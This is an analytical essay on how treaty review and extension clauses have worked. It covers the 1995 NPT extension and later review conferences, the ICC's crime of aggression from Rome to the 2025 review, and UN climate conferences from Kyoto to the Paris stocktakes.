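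On 11 May he told the conference that a majority clearly existed and a vote was unnecessary. He asked if anyone objected, heard nothing and declared the decision adopted. The delegates who opposed it then explained why for the record. Malaysia said there was no consensus for indefinite extension and that a secret ballot would have produced another result. Nigeria said it could not support the decision but would not block the majority. Egypt and Syria refused to endorse a permanent treaty as long as Israel stayed outside it.

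The decision had consensus in the procedural sense, because no one formally objected before its adoption. The device worked because opponents had to accept only a fact they could hardly deny. The 1985 conference had done something similar when it recorded a disagreement about a test ban and adopted the rest of its declaration by consensus. In 1995, however, the decision's supporters also had the right to call a vote and probably the numbers to win it, so an objection would have embarrassed them but not stopped them.

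Accounts still differ on how solid the majority was. Du Preez says that many non-aligned delegates signed Canada's list without instructions from their capitals. He cites two advocacy groups that reviewed the delegations' statements and counted 63 to 73 in favour of unconditional, indefinite extension and about 92 undecided or in favour of something else. Adolfo Taylhardat, who resigned as head of Venezuela's delegation when his government changed sides, told Welsh that a free vote would never have approved permanence. He summed up the pressure on poorer countries as "You better think of what we do for you." Westdal agreed that powerful states had applied pressure but denied that threats or bribes had decided the outcome.

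The best evidence that a majority supported permanent extension is an estimate by an opponent, Indonesia's ambassador Nugroho Wisnumurti. He complained of arm-twisting, but thought a vote would have produced perhaps 38 abstentions and votes against, which would have left far more than 90 in favour. The 111 sponsors had also allowed the conference to publish their names, and most would have found it awkward to vote differently in an open vote. The result of a secret ballot is much harder to guess, because Wisnumurti also said that supporters resisted one because they were unsure of their numbers.

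### What each side gave

The conference adopted the extension along with two other decisions and a resolution. NTI's *Decisions and Resolution Adopted at the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* contains the texts.

The decision on stronger reviews added a preparatory meeting, normally of ten working days, in each of the three years before a review conference. These meetings would discuss how to carry out the treaty as well as make practical arrangements. The review conferences would judge the last period and set goals for the next. Indonesia pressed for the longer meetings and for explicit links between the decisions.

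A second decision set out principles and objectives against which the parties could measure progress. The objectives included a comprehensive test ban by 1996, immediate negotiations on a treaty to stop the production of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states accepted these aims but resisted a timetable for disarmament. Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico told Welsh that these states had committed themselves to little new. Four of the five had already accepted 1996 as the date for the test ban, he said, and perhaps only France had made a concession.

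The Middle East resolution came last and nearly undid the rest of the agreement. Fourteen Arab states submitted a draft that called on Israel by name to join the treaty. The United States would not single Israel out and suggested also naming Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates, which had not yet joined either. The Arab states rejected this because those countries had no nuclear facilities. The compromise text named no country and called on all states in the region to join and to work towards a zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Arab states would not sponsor the weaker text, so the United States, Russia and Britain did, which gave those three governments some responsibility for carrying it out.

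The non-nuclear states thus gave up any future decision on how long the treaty would last, and the nuclear-weapon states accepted more frequent scrutiny and some specific aims. But the two sides' commitments were not equally binding. Dhanapala described the extension as legally binding and the decisions on reviews and principles as politically binding. Iran told the conference that it had agreed to a "conditional" indefinite extension. The nuclear-weapon states regarded each decision as independent, and the wording supports this view, since it does not end the extension if they break their promises. South Africa had intended this; Goosen told Welsh that conditions which might end the treaty were unacceptable.

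The parties had made the treaty permanent but could not agree on how well it was working. The review closed on 12 May without a final declaration, chiefly because they disagreed about disarmament. Dhanapala's consultations had also drawn senior diplomats away from the committee handling that issue.

### What became of the promises

Governments met the date for completing a test-ban treaty, opening the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty for signature in September 1996. The treaty is still not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

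The principles also asked the nuclear-weapon states to exercise "utmost restraint" until the ban took effect. China tested a weapon on 15 May 1995, four days after the extension, and again in August. France announced a new series of tests in June and began it in September (Acronym Institute 1995). Jacques Chirac's election as president during the conference's final week may explain the French tests better than the extension does, although the timing looks cynical.

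Negotiations on fissile material should have begun immediately. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that was to conduct them, agreed on a mandate in March 1995 but had not set up a committee by September. It set one up for a few weeks in 1998, and there is still no treaty.

The record on disarmament is more mixed. The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from around 40,000 warheads in 1995 to roughly 12,000, mainly because the United States and Russia retired Cold War weapons. Critics of the 1995 extension should acknowledge this large reduction, but the two governments made their cuts through bilateral agreements or on their own, so it is hard to credit the NPT conference with much of it. Their last treaty limiting strategic weapons, New START, has expired without a successor, and China is expanding its arsenal.

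The Middle East zone has not been created. The three countries that Washington had wanted to name beside Israel all joined the NPT within about two years, but Israel has not. In 2010 the parties tried to revive the promise by agreeing that the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution and the UN Secretary-General would convene a conference on the zone in 2012, with all the states of the region attending. In November 2012 the United States announced that the conference could not take place, citing conditions in the region and a lack of agreement on terms. The parties needed Israel to attend, but Israel was not a party to the treaty and had accepted no duty to come.

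### The reviews since 1995

The parties have held six review conferences since the extension. Four ended without an agreed outcome document, including the last three.

| Year | Outcome | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Final document with 13 practical steps on disarmament | The nuclear-weapon states negotiated directly with a coalition of middle powers |
| 2005 | No agreement on substance | A long fight over the agenda, largely about the status of earlier promises, used up much of the month |
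| 2010 | Agreed plan with 22 actions on disarmament | The plan included a conference on the Middle East zone, set for 2012 |
| 2015 | No agreement | The United States, with Britain and Canada, objected to a new plan for the Middle East conference |
| 2022 | No agreement | Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying |
| 2026 | No agreement | The United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran |

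The strengthened review process began badly. Before 1995, when only Article VIII(3) governed reviews, preparatory meetings had dealt mostly with procedure. In 1997 the parties began negotiating recommendations, but in 1998 they agreed on almost nothing, and in 1999 they left their main disagreements to the review conference. The Acronym Institute judged that the nuclear-weapon states seemed to regret how much they had accepted in 1995.

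The 2000 conference nevertheless succeeded. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Sweden had formed the New Agenda Coalition to press for disarmament, and they negotiated privately with the nuclear-weapon states. The result included an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate nuclear arsenals. As Kimball and Rydell recount in *The NPT in 1995* (2020), the 13 steps went further than the 1995 principles, and the parties added the 22 actions in 2010. But in each new document, the parties mostly called for progress on the same unfinished tasks.

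The rules of procedure have allowed votes at review conferences, but by custom the parties decide on substance by consensus, so one determined government can prevent a result. The dissenters in 1995 knew that the majority could outvote them on the extension. At the reviews, neither they nor a nuclear-weapon state that dislikes a paragraph on disarmament has had to worry about being outvoted.

### The conference of 2026

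Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese ambassador who presided over the 2026 review conference, circulated a first draft early to leave more time for bargaining. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), he said he had put forward four versions. Flatoff and Kimball, in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), call the last text the fifth, perhaps because they count the initial draft as well as the revisions. The text shrank from 13 pages to eight.

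Viet removed or softened much of what the non-nuclear states had wanted. The cuts included no-first-use policies, a successor to New START, and limits on the production of fissile material. Viet also removed the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. That principle had been central to the case for making the treaty permanent in 1995. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments, although most other states kept the language supporting the test ban.

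On the final day, delegates received a text that omitted earlier paragraphs on North Korea and on safety principles for the occupied plant in Ukraine, both apparently cut because of Russian objections. One paragraph was still in square brackets, which usually mark disputed passages. It said that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused and also objected that Viet had dropped an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under international inspection.

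Viet could have put the text to the conference anyway. Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), explains that this is one of a president's strongest powers, because it forces an objector to block an agreement in front of everyone. The objector would have been Iran or the United States, depending on the wording Viet chose, and he decided not to force either to block it. On 22 May he announced that the conference could not agree and that he would not put the document forward. He later told reporters that no state had blocked consensus, since he had seen that the conference had not reached one, and that he wanted to remain neutral.

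His decision avoided a formal objection, but the parties still quarreled over who was to blame. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the final text and accused Iran of holding the other parties hostage. He proposed saving the paragraphs on stronger reviews as a separate decision. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China opposed it, and Viet found no consensus. Those paragraphs had already been weakened. Earlier drafts would have required the nuclear-weapon states to present reports for open discussion in every review cycle, while the last draft asked for reports only in the next cycle, with the discussion held in private.

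One paragraph does not explain the whole failure. Elbahtimy thinks that several other disagreements could have stopped the text, and that it was so weak that many of the treaty's usual supporters did not care whether it was adopted. Failure also carried no immediate penalty. The treaty remained in force, and the parties had already agreed that morning to meet again in 2031.

Some analysts doubt that a conference should be judged by whether it agrees on a document. *The False Binary* (2026), published before the conference by the British security think tank BASIC, argues against treating a lack of consensus as failure and describes the link between consensus and progress as uneven. The history since 1995 supports the claim of an uneven link, since the parties left many of the promises they made in 2000 and 2010 unfulfilled. Elbahtimy replies that three failures in a row show that the parties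 no longer agree on what the treaty is for, and that a treaty depends on their continuing political support. Elbahtimy's point seems stronger for 2026. A conference can do useful work without a common text, but the parties spent four weeks trying to write one and could not agree even after Viet had removed most of the draft's demands.

### Did permanence give away the leverage?

Critics of the 1995 decision argue that it took away the non-nuclear states' leverage, because the nuclear powers no longer needed their agreement to renew the treaty. Nigeria warned at the time that indefinite extension removed the urgency from disarmament negotiations, and Taylhardat regretted that there would be no more extension conferences.

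There is some evidence that the deadline worked as they say. In the months before the conference, the United States dropped its demand for an easy exit from the test ban after ten years, and Britain and France gave up their claim to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April, six days before the opening, the Security Council adopted a resolution on security assurances for non-nuclear states. Dhanapala and Rydell treat these steps as part of the campaign for votes, but they also say the nuclear powers tried to concede as little as possible. On other questions, such as access to civil nuclear technology, those powers barely changed their positions. Even when their bargaining power was greatest, the non-nuclear states obtained only a date for a treaty already under negotiation and promises they could not enforce.

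One reason is that the non-nuclear states could not easily threaten to let the treaty lapse, because it protected them from their neighbours' bombs. South Africa had concluded that it was safer inside the treaty than it had been with nuclear weapons. Mbeki held that the treaty was too valuable to put at risk, and the nuclear powers could see that many other governments agreed. The non-nuclear states could more believably have threatened to grant only a limited extension, which would have kept the treaty in force and brought the nuclear powers back to ask for another. Du Preez, who helped to prepare South Africa's position, accepts that making the treaty permanent eroded this leverage.

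Westdal's answer was "permanence with accountability". In his view, the extension also made the nuclear powers' duty to disarm permanent, and the principles and stronger reviews would let other states press them on it continuously instead of once in 25 years. The success of 2000 supports him, because the New Agenda Coalition won, without any deadline, stronger language on disarmament than the parties had agreed in 1995. But the nuclear powers could still decline to do what they had agreed, and by 2026 they could strike out the principle that permanence did not entitle them to keep their weapons. Yearly meetings gave the other states more chances to complain, but those states no longer had a decision on extension to withhold.

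The record of the reviews does not settle the matter. Two of the four conferences before 1995 produced an agreed declaration, compared with two of the six since. These numbers are too small to show a trend, and the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East would have strained any review process. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 failed while the extension was still undecided, and the 1990 conference failed over the test ban.

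The non-nuclear states can still threaten to withdraw. Under Article X(1), any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Dhanapala and Rydell warn that dissatisfied states might use this right even if they did not want nuclear weapons. But a state that leaves gives up the treaty's benefits and invites suspicion about its intentions, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. The right to withdraw is a poor substitute for a decision that all the parties must take together on a known date.

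Du Preez defends the treaty's permanent extension because he suspects that the parties could not have agreed to renew it later. If they had chosen 25-year periods in 1995, the next decision would have fallen to the conference planned for 2020, which the pandemic delayed until 2022. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and the parties could not agree even on an ordinary final document.

This is a serious argument, but it depends on how the clause would have worked. Russia could block the 2022 document because review conferences act by consensus. It could not have blocked renewal alone if a majority were enough, as under Article X(2). What would have happened without a vote matters even more. Under South Africa's original option, each new period needed a positive vote, so the treaty could have lapsed if the vote failed or was never held. Under Indonesia's draft, the next period would have begun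 automatically unless the parties voted against it, so a deadlock in 2022 would have left the treaty in force.

Indonesia's draft was therefore much safer than defenders of permanence tend to admit, but it offered less leverage than its supporters hoped. To use the deadline against the nuclear powers, a majority would have had to threaten to end a treaty that most members wanted to keep. A clause that required a positive vote would have frightened the nuclear powers more, but in 2022 it would also have put the treaty at risk for everyone else.

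## A moral and legal question deferred by treaty: the crime of aggression

In 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide how long the treaty would last. The founders of the International Criminal Court (ICC) left a later conference to decide when a leader who starts a war commits a crime, which is closer to a moral question. They could not agree in 1998, so they listed aggression among the Court's crimes without defining it. A conference defined it in 2010, but governments still disagree about whose leaders the Court should be able to try.

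States had struggled to define the crime of aggression for half a century. Kreß, a law professor who advised Germany's delegations from the Rome conference onwards, traces the failed attempts in *On the Activation of ICC Jurisdiction over the Crime of Aggression* (2018). In 1946, the Nuremberg judges called starting a war of aggression "the supreme international crime". The UN General Assembly adopted a definition of aggression in 1974, but the definition attached criminal responsibility only to a "war of aggression" and left that term undefined.

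### How the founders postponed the question

The Rome conference adopted the Court's treaty on 17 July 1998, three days after the Non-Aligned Movement submitted the proposal that led to a compromise on aggression. Article 5 of the United Nations' *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998) lists aggression beside genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. However, under the article's original second paragraph, the Court could not try anyone for aggression until the parties adopted a provision defining the crime and setting the conditions for jurisdiction. This provision also had to be consistent with the UN Charter, under which the Security Council determines whether an act of aggression has occurred.

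Therefore, unless the talks produced an agreement, nobody would stand trial for aggression. A government that feared prosecution lost nothing if the talks dragged on. Those who wanted aggression prosecuted had secured only its place on the list of crimes.

Under Article 123, the UN Secretary-General "shall convene a Review Conference to consider any amendments to this Statute" seven years after the Statute entered into force. Because the article set a date and gave the duty to a named official, nobody had to request the conference or vote to hold it. The conference's task was defined much more loosely. It only had to "consider" amendments, and the article does not mention aggression, although the review could include the list of crimes.

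Under Article 121, the conference could adopt an amendment by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of all the parties. Most amendments bind every party once seven-eighths have ratified them, but an amendment to Article 5 binds only the parties that accept it. The Court may not try a crime covered by such an amendment if nationals of a party that has not accepted it commit the crime, or if the crime takes place on that party's territory. Governments were still disputing this rule on the last night of negotiations in 2017.

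### Twelve years of preparation

The founders also instructed a Preparatory Commission to draft a provision on aggression. Under the founding resolution in Barriga and Kreß's *The Travaux Préparatoires of the Crime of Aggression* (2012), any state that had signed the Rome conference's Final Act or been invited to the conference could take part, even if it did not join the Court. Kreß judges that the Commission made no significant progress on aggression between 1998 and 2002.

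The new Special Working Group on the Crime of Aggression did much better between 2003 and 2009. It belonged to the Assembly of States Parties, the yearly meeting of the Court's members, and held some of its discussions at Princeton University. Kreß gives much of the credit to a few diplomats, including Christian Wenaweser of Liechtenstein and Prince Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein of Jordan. States outside the treaty negotiated on equal terms with the parties. The agreement on the definition remained in place after the United States returned late to the talks.

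The working group adopted its proposals by consensus in February 2009. According to the *Report of the Working Group on the Crime of Aggression* (Review Conference of the Rome Statute, 2010), no disputed passages remained in the definition by the time delegates reached Kampala, Uganda. Delegates had also agreed that a case could reach the Court in the same three ways as for other crimes: a state or the Security Council could refer it, or the Prosecutor could act independently. They still disagreed about whether the alleged aggressor's government must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction over aggression, and about what the Prosecutor could do if the Security Council had not found that aggression had occurred.

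Taking up the definition first probably made agreement easier. A government could accept a definition in 2009 and still argue in 2010 that the Court should not apply it to its own leaders.

### What counts as aggression

Under the definition, a person commits the crime by planning, preparing, initiating or executing an act of aggression while in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action. This covers presidents and senior generals but not ordinary soldiers. The acts, such as invasion, bombardment and blockade, come from the General Assembly's 1974 list. The act's character, gravity and scale must also make it a "manifest" violation of the UN Charter.

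Kreß regards the word "manifest" as the key to the agreement. It excludes minor incidents, such as a brief exchange of fire across a border, and uses of force whose legality is seriously disputed. Some delegates at Kampala wanted to remove the threshold because they thought every act of aggression was a manifest violation. Others wanted an explicit statement that efforts to prevent genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity would not qualify. The conference accepted neither proposal.

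States thus agreed on the clear cases and left the hardest moral ones to the judges. A prosecutor could use the definition against a leader who annexed a neighbour, but it gives much less guidance on a leader who invades to stop a massacre without the Security Council's permission.

### What the Kampala conference decided

The Statute entered into force on 1 July 2002. The Secretary-General convened the conference on 7 August 2009, about five weeks after the seven years had passed, and it met from 31 May to 11 June 2010. Delegates stopped the conference clocks on the last night to finish in time. The resolution is officially dated 11 June, but McDougall, in *The Crime of Aggression under the Rome Statute*, puts its adoption at 12.17 a.m. the next day.

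The Review Conference of the Rome Statute adopted the definition by consensus in its resolution *The crime of aggression* (2010), which set different limits on jurisdiction depending on how a case reaches the Court. If the Security Council refers a case, the Court can try the leaders of any state, even one that has not accepted its jurisdiction. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a referral.

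If a party refers the case or the Prosecutor acts independently, the Court has no jurisdiction over aggression committed by nationals of states outside the treaty or on those states' territory. A party can exempt itself by lodging a declaration. The Prosecutor must first check whether the Security Council has determined that aggression took place. If the Council has not done so within six months, the Prosecutor may proceed with the permission of the Court's Pre-Trial Division, unless the Council suspends the investigation.

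The exemption for outsiders applies only to aggression. The Court can try the other three crimes when a non-party's nationals commit them on a party's territory. For example, it has issued an arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, but it cannot charge him with aggression for the invasion itself, because Russia is not a party and can veto a referral.

The Court could not use even these limited powers until thirty parties had ratified the amendments and a year had passed. The parties also had to take another decision after 1 January 2017, by the same majority as for an amendment. The chair had suggested a delay to reassure delegations, some of which thought the Court too young for such cases.

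Several governments accepted the result without endorsing it. The conference's official records (Review Conference of the Rome Statute, 2010) show that Japan complained that the text gave nationals of non-parties "blanket and automatic impunity", but said it would not stand in the way. France declined to associate itself with a text that let the Court proceed without a Security Council finding, but did not oppose consensus. China, Russia and the United States, which attended as observers, also defended the Council's authority. Iran, another observer, complained instead that a rigid minority had restricted the Court too much.

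### The price of activation in 2017

The thirtieth ratification came on 26 June 2016, and the parties spent much of 2017 preparing for the final decision, this time in talks open only to parties. According to the ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report on the facilitation on the activation of the jurisdiction* (2017), everyone broadly supported activation but disagreed about what they had accepted in Kampala.

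If a party that had not ratified the amendments attacked one that had, the Court could, on the wider reading, try the attacker's leaders unless their government had opted out by declaration. Supporters pointed out that the Kampala resolution allows a state to opt out before ratifying, which would be pointless if it were already exempt. On the narrower reading, the attacker would be exempt because Article 121 protects any party that has not accepted an amendment to the list of crimes. Canada, Colombia, France, Japan, Norway and Britain took this view in a joint paper. Defenders of this view answered that opting out was still useful because a government could ratify to protect its territory and then exempt its nationals.

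More than 30 delegations wanted to activate the jurisdiction and leave the dispute to the judges. Others proposed compromises. Under one, the Court would treat a government's written statement of the narrower view as a declaration opting out. Under another, any party that wanted an exemption could put its name on a list. Either would have protected French and British leaders, but only if their governments openly asked for it. Kreß recounts that France and Britain rejected both ideas and insisted that all the parties confirm the narrower reading.

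The majority could have called a vote. Kreß says many delegations doubted that it was wise to outvote two such important states on so sensitive a matter, and were also unsure of the result. The majority was unwilling to vote, so it gave way in the early hours of 15 December 2017. The agreement still almost collapsed over whether a sentence on the judges' independence belonged in the preamble or the main text. At the 1995 NPT conference, by contrast, the opponents had yielded because the majority could outvote them.

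The Court's jurisdiction over aggression began on 17 July 2018, exactly twenty years after the Statute was adopted. An observer reports in the Public International Law & Policy Group's *ASP Plenary Meetings* (2018) that none of the states that spoke was genuinely happy with the text. The table shows whose leaders the Court can try under the Kampala amendments and the 2017 decision.

| The leader's state | If the Security Council refers the case | If a party refers it or the Prosecutor acts independently |
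|---|---|---|
| Not a party to the Statute | Yes | No |
| A party that has not ratified the amendments | Yes | No |
| A party that has ratified but opted out | Yes | No |
| A party that has ratified and not opted out | Yes | Yes, if the attacked state has also ratified |

The judges might still adopt the wider reading, since the 2017 resolution reaffirms their independence. Unless they do, the Court can act without the Security Council only when one ratifying state attacks another. Governments that ratified chose to expose their own leaders to trial, and they probably do not include those most likely to commit aggression.

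### The review of 2025

The Kampala conference had also decided to review the amendments seven years after the jurisdiction began. Its working group chair had suggested such a clause to accommodate delegations that had made concessions. Some delegates had warned that it might only delay resolving outstanding issues.

The review took place in New York from 7 to 9 July 2025. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed bringing the Court's jurisdiction over aggression into line with its jurisdiction over the other crimes. Their amendment would keep the definition of aggression but remove the exemption for non-parties and the right to opt out. The Court could then act if either the state under attack or the leader's own state had accepted its jurisdiction over aggression. The ICC Assembly of States Parties' *Report of the Working Group on Amendments* (2025) lists 37 states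 in a group of friends of the proposal.

Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand and Britain offered a rival draft. They argued that states needed more time to reach consensus, and proposed holding a review conference once a set share of the parties, provisionally two-thirds, had ratified the Kampala amendments. This would have required 84 of the 125 parties, and 48 had ratified so far. At the average pace since 2010, the remaining 36 ratifications would have taken about eleven years. France, Britain and others could also have delayed the conference by not ratifying.

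The parties disagreed about how the main proposal would have taken effect had they adopted it. If it needed ratification by seven-eighths of the parties, about 110 would have had to accept it, more than twice as many as had ratified the Kampala amendments. If it bound only the states that accepted it, as Liechtenstein's accompanying draft provided, the parties would probably have repeated their 2017 argument about the leaders of states that did not.

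The meeting ended without an amendment. In *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025), a resolution adopted by consensus on 9 July, the Assembly committed itself to "strengthening the jurisdiction of the Court over the crime of aggression". It created a subgroup to continue the work and scheduled a two-day meeting for 2027. A special session in 2029 will consider the proposal again, along with other possible routes. Governments have therefore set a year for the next attempt, unlike the UN members who agreed in 1955 to meet "at an appropriate time", but they have promised only to consider the amendment.

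*Outcome of the Special Session*, by GIPA, a group that campaigns against aggression, reports that France, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and Japan blocked progress although most of the parties present supported the amendment. This may be true, but a majority of those present would not have been enough, because the sponsors needed two-thirds of all the parties. The 37 declared friends were fewer than half that number. Several delegations had also insisted shortly before the session that any decision be made by consensus.

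### A real answer or a bought agreement?

The Rome Statute's clause passes the first three tests of whether a conference clause worked. The conference met, took up aggression and adopted a definition. The clause may be only partly responsible for the meeting, since from the same date any party could have proposed an amendment to the yearly Assembly. The clause does less well on the fourth test, whether the parties carried out the decision. The jurisdiction is active, but by July 2025 only 49 of the 125 parties had ratified the amendments and the Court had opened no investigation into aggression. The amendments may have deterred some aggression, but the Court's narrow reach is a simpler explanation for the lack of cases.

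On a favourable reading, states deferred a question they could not answer, prepared properly and then answered it. The definition strongly supports this reading, because governments had failed to agree on one for decades and have not reopened it since Kampala. But postponing the question was not enough. The founders gave the Preparatory Commission the task in 1998, and four years later it had made little progress. The later progress came from a specialised group that had committed leaders and an approaching conference, and it built on a list of acts that governments had accepted in 1974.

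Critics can reply that states reached agreement by exempting the governments most likely to need the Court's attention. The United States, Russia and China are not parties to the treaty, so the Court can try their leaders for aggression only if the Security Council refers the case, and each of them can veto that. France and Britain have the same veto and, since 2017, have also benefited from the narrower reading of the Court's jurisdiction. But the three outside powers had no votes at Kampala, so the parties who exempted them were probably trying to avoid a conflict with them, not to win votes. France and Britain, for their part, could point to a protection that had been in the Statute since 1998.

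In 1998 the founders postponed defining aggression and deciding when the Court may try it. The critics are right that the states with the most to lose largely got their way on jurisdiction. This also makes the agreed definition less of an achievement, since a government can more easily condemn aggression in general when its own leaders face little risk of trial. But the critics' account doesn't explain why the working group agreed on the definition in 2009, before anyone knew what exemptions Kampala would produce, or why supporters of wider jurisdiction still want to apply the same definition to everyone.

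## Yearly climate conferences and five-yearly stocktakes

The parties to the Rome Statute will next hold a special session on aggression in 2029, four years after the last one. Under Article 7 of the 1992 climate convention, by contrast, the conference of the parties (COP) meets every year by default, without anyone having to request it. The COP has met 31 times since 1995 and missed only 2020, when the pandemic delayed the session by a year.

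Article 7 also requires the COP to keep the treaty's implementation under regular review. A secretariat, now based in Bonn, prepares the sessions. When governments added the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, they used the same conference for both treaties. A government therefore always has a meeting where it can raise a climate question, although it may not get an answer there.

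### Deciding without a voting rule

The convention required the first COP to adopt its own rules of procedure by consensus. Rule 42 of the draft, on voting, gave the parties alternatives to choose between. Oil exporters opposed majority voting, other governments disagreed about how to decide financial questions, and the parties have never made the choice. They agree each year to apply the draft rules without rule 42, and did so again in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, according to the *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) from IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations. Without a voting rule, the COP takes almost all its decisions by consensus.

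The president of the session judges whether a consensus exists, usually by asking for objections and bringing down the gavel if there are none. In Belém, the president made this judgement in a few seconds, and it caused a long quarrel. Governments and experts had spent two years choosing indicators to measure how well countries are adapting to climate change. Late in the second week, the Brazilian presidency proposed a shorter list of 59. A group of South American states rejected it, complaining that the parties had not helped to write it and that its indicators did not come from the experts' list.

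At the closing session, the president, André Corrêa do Lago, quickly gavelled the list through. Panama, Uruguay and several others protested that they had raised their flags to object before the gavel fell and that those on the podium had ignored them. Corrêa do Lago suspended the session for more than an hour. He then said he regretted that nobody had told him about the flags. He reported that the secretariat had confirmed the decision stood, and suggested more work on the indicators the following June.

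So a decision can count as consensual even when several governments have tried to stop it. Presidents have even adopted decisions over a country's open objection. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the COP did this to Bolivia and told the delegates that consensus did not give one country a veto. A president could hardly treat the European Union or Saudi Arabia this way. The consensus rule protects a state in proportion to the trouble it could cause afterwards, whereas a formal veto would protect it regardless.

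In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed letting the COP vote when every effort at consensus had failed. They shrewdly framed the proposal as an amendment to the convention. The parties can adopt rules of procedure only by consensus, but three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt an amendment if consensus fails. The amendment would still need ratification by three-quarters of all the parties, or 149 of 198, and would bind only those that ratified it. It is hard to see how a conference could work if a majority could outvote some of its members but not others. The parties have held the proposal in abeyance since 2018, so it stays on the agenda but is not discussed.

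### The review that led to Kyoto, and the one that never finished

In the 1992 convention, developed countries accepted only a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the decade. Article 4(2)(d) required the first COP to review whether this was adequate. The parties met in Berlin in 1995, concluded that it was not, and opened negotiations on stronger commitments. In December 1997 they adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set a numerical target for each developed country.

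Few review clauses have achieved as much as this one. It named the session that had to act, and governments could answer its question with yes or no. It also helped that most of the governments answering were from developing countries, for which the Berlin decision ruled out new commitments.

The same paragraph of the convention required a second review by 31 December 1998. IISD reports that the parties could not agree on it and have held it in abeyance since 2001. They have postponed it at each of more than twenty yearly meetings, including the one in Belém. The duty was worded as before, but the politics had changed because developed countries now had targets under Kyoto. A second finding of inadequacy would have raised the question of whether China, India and other developing countries should accept targets too. Developing countries preferred to discuss whether the developed ones were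 keeping their existing promises.

### Kyoto's duty to start early

Kyoto's targets covered only 2008 to 2012. Its drafters expected a second set to take a long time to negotiate, so Article 3(9) required the parties to begin considering it at least seven years before the first period ended, which meant by the end of 2005.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 February 2005 | The Kyoto Protocol enters into force |
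| December 2005 | The parties' first meeting, in Montreal, opens talks on the second period, about three weeks before the deadline |
| 8 December 2012 | The parties adopt the second period's targets in the Doha Amendment |
| 31 December 2012 | The first period ends |
| 1 January 2013 | The second period begins |
| 2 October 2020 | The amendment reaches the 144 acceptances it needs |
| 31 December 2020 | The amendment enters into force, and the second period ends |

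The second period's targets therefore became binding under the amendment on the day they expired. No party had broken Article 3(9), which required the talks to begin on time but set no date for finishing them.

The drafters' estimate of seven years was almost exactly right for the negotiations, but it left no time for ratification. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the Protocol's 192 parties, most of them developing countries with no targets and little reason to hurry. The European Union and some other parties applied their targets through their own laws in the meantime, so the delay did less harm than one would expect from the dates.

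The clause also could not bind the main emitters to new targets. Under the Protocol, the parties could not give a country a new target without its written consent. Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined one for the second period, Canada left the Protocol, and the United States had never joined. The countries that accepted second-period targets produced only about 15 per cent of the world's emissions. A duty to start talks early is useful when the parties want a result and might run out of time, but several of these parties no longer wanted one.

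### The Paris cycle of pledges and stocktakes

Under the Paris Agreement, governments no longer negotiate each other's targets. Each party writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and every five years submits a new one that is supposed to go further than the last. Every five years from 2023, the parties also hold a global stocktake to assess their collective progress towards the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Each stocktake is meant to inform the pledges due two years later.

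The cycle has no end date, and no party can stop it by refusing to negotiate, because the treaty leaves little to negotiate. It sets when governments must submit pledges and lets each government decide what to pledge. A pledge takes effect as soon as a government files it, without the eight-year wait for ratification that undermined Kyoto's second period. But the stocktake assesses the parties only as a group, so it does not assess whether a particular country has promised too little.

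The parties completed the first stocktake in Dubai in December 2023. Their decision called on countries to contribute to tripling the world's renewable energy capacity and doubling the rate of improvement in energy efficiency by 2030. It also called for "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", language that no earlier COP had agreed on. It encouraged each party to align its next pledge with the 1.5°C limit. "Calls on" and "encourages" are among the weaker verbs that a COP can use, and the decision let each country determine how it would contribute.

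Those next pledges were due on 10 February 2025, nine months before the Belém conference. Only 13 of the 195 parties met the deadline. One of them was the United States, which had filed under President Biden but had since announced that it was leaving the agreement. The secretariat indicated that filing by September would be acceptable. IISD notes that more than a third of the parties had still not filed when the conference opened in November. The agreement sets no penalty for late filing, and governments faced little embarrassment because so many were late.

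The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares the pledges with the goals every year. In its October 2026 summary (in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026), it counts new pledges from around two-thirds of all countries. If governments carried these out in full, global emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent between 2025 and 2035. UNEP says a 45 per cent cut is needed to bring warming back to about 1.5°C by 2100, after a peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C. It says staying within 1.5°C with little or no overshoot is no longer possible.

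UNEP also expresses the gap in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. In 2035, annual emissions would be 16 billion tonnes above the path back to 1.5°C and 6 billion above a path that stays below 2°C. The world emitted 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. UNEP changed its 1.5°C benchmark this year to a path that starts later and allows more overshoot. Under the previous benchmark, the 16 billion gap would have been 25 billion.

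### Belém and Antalya

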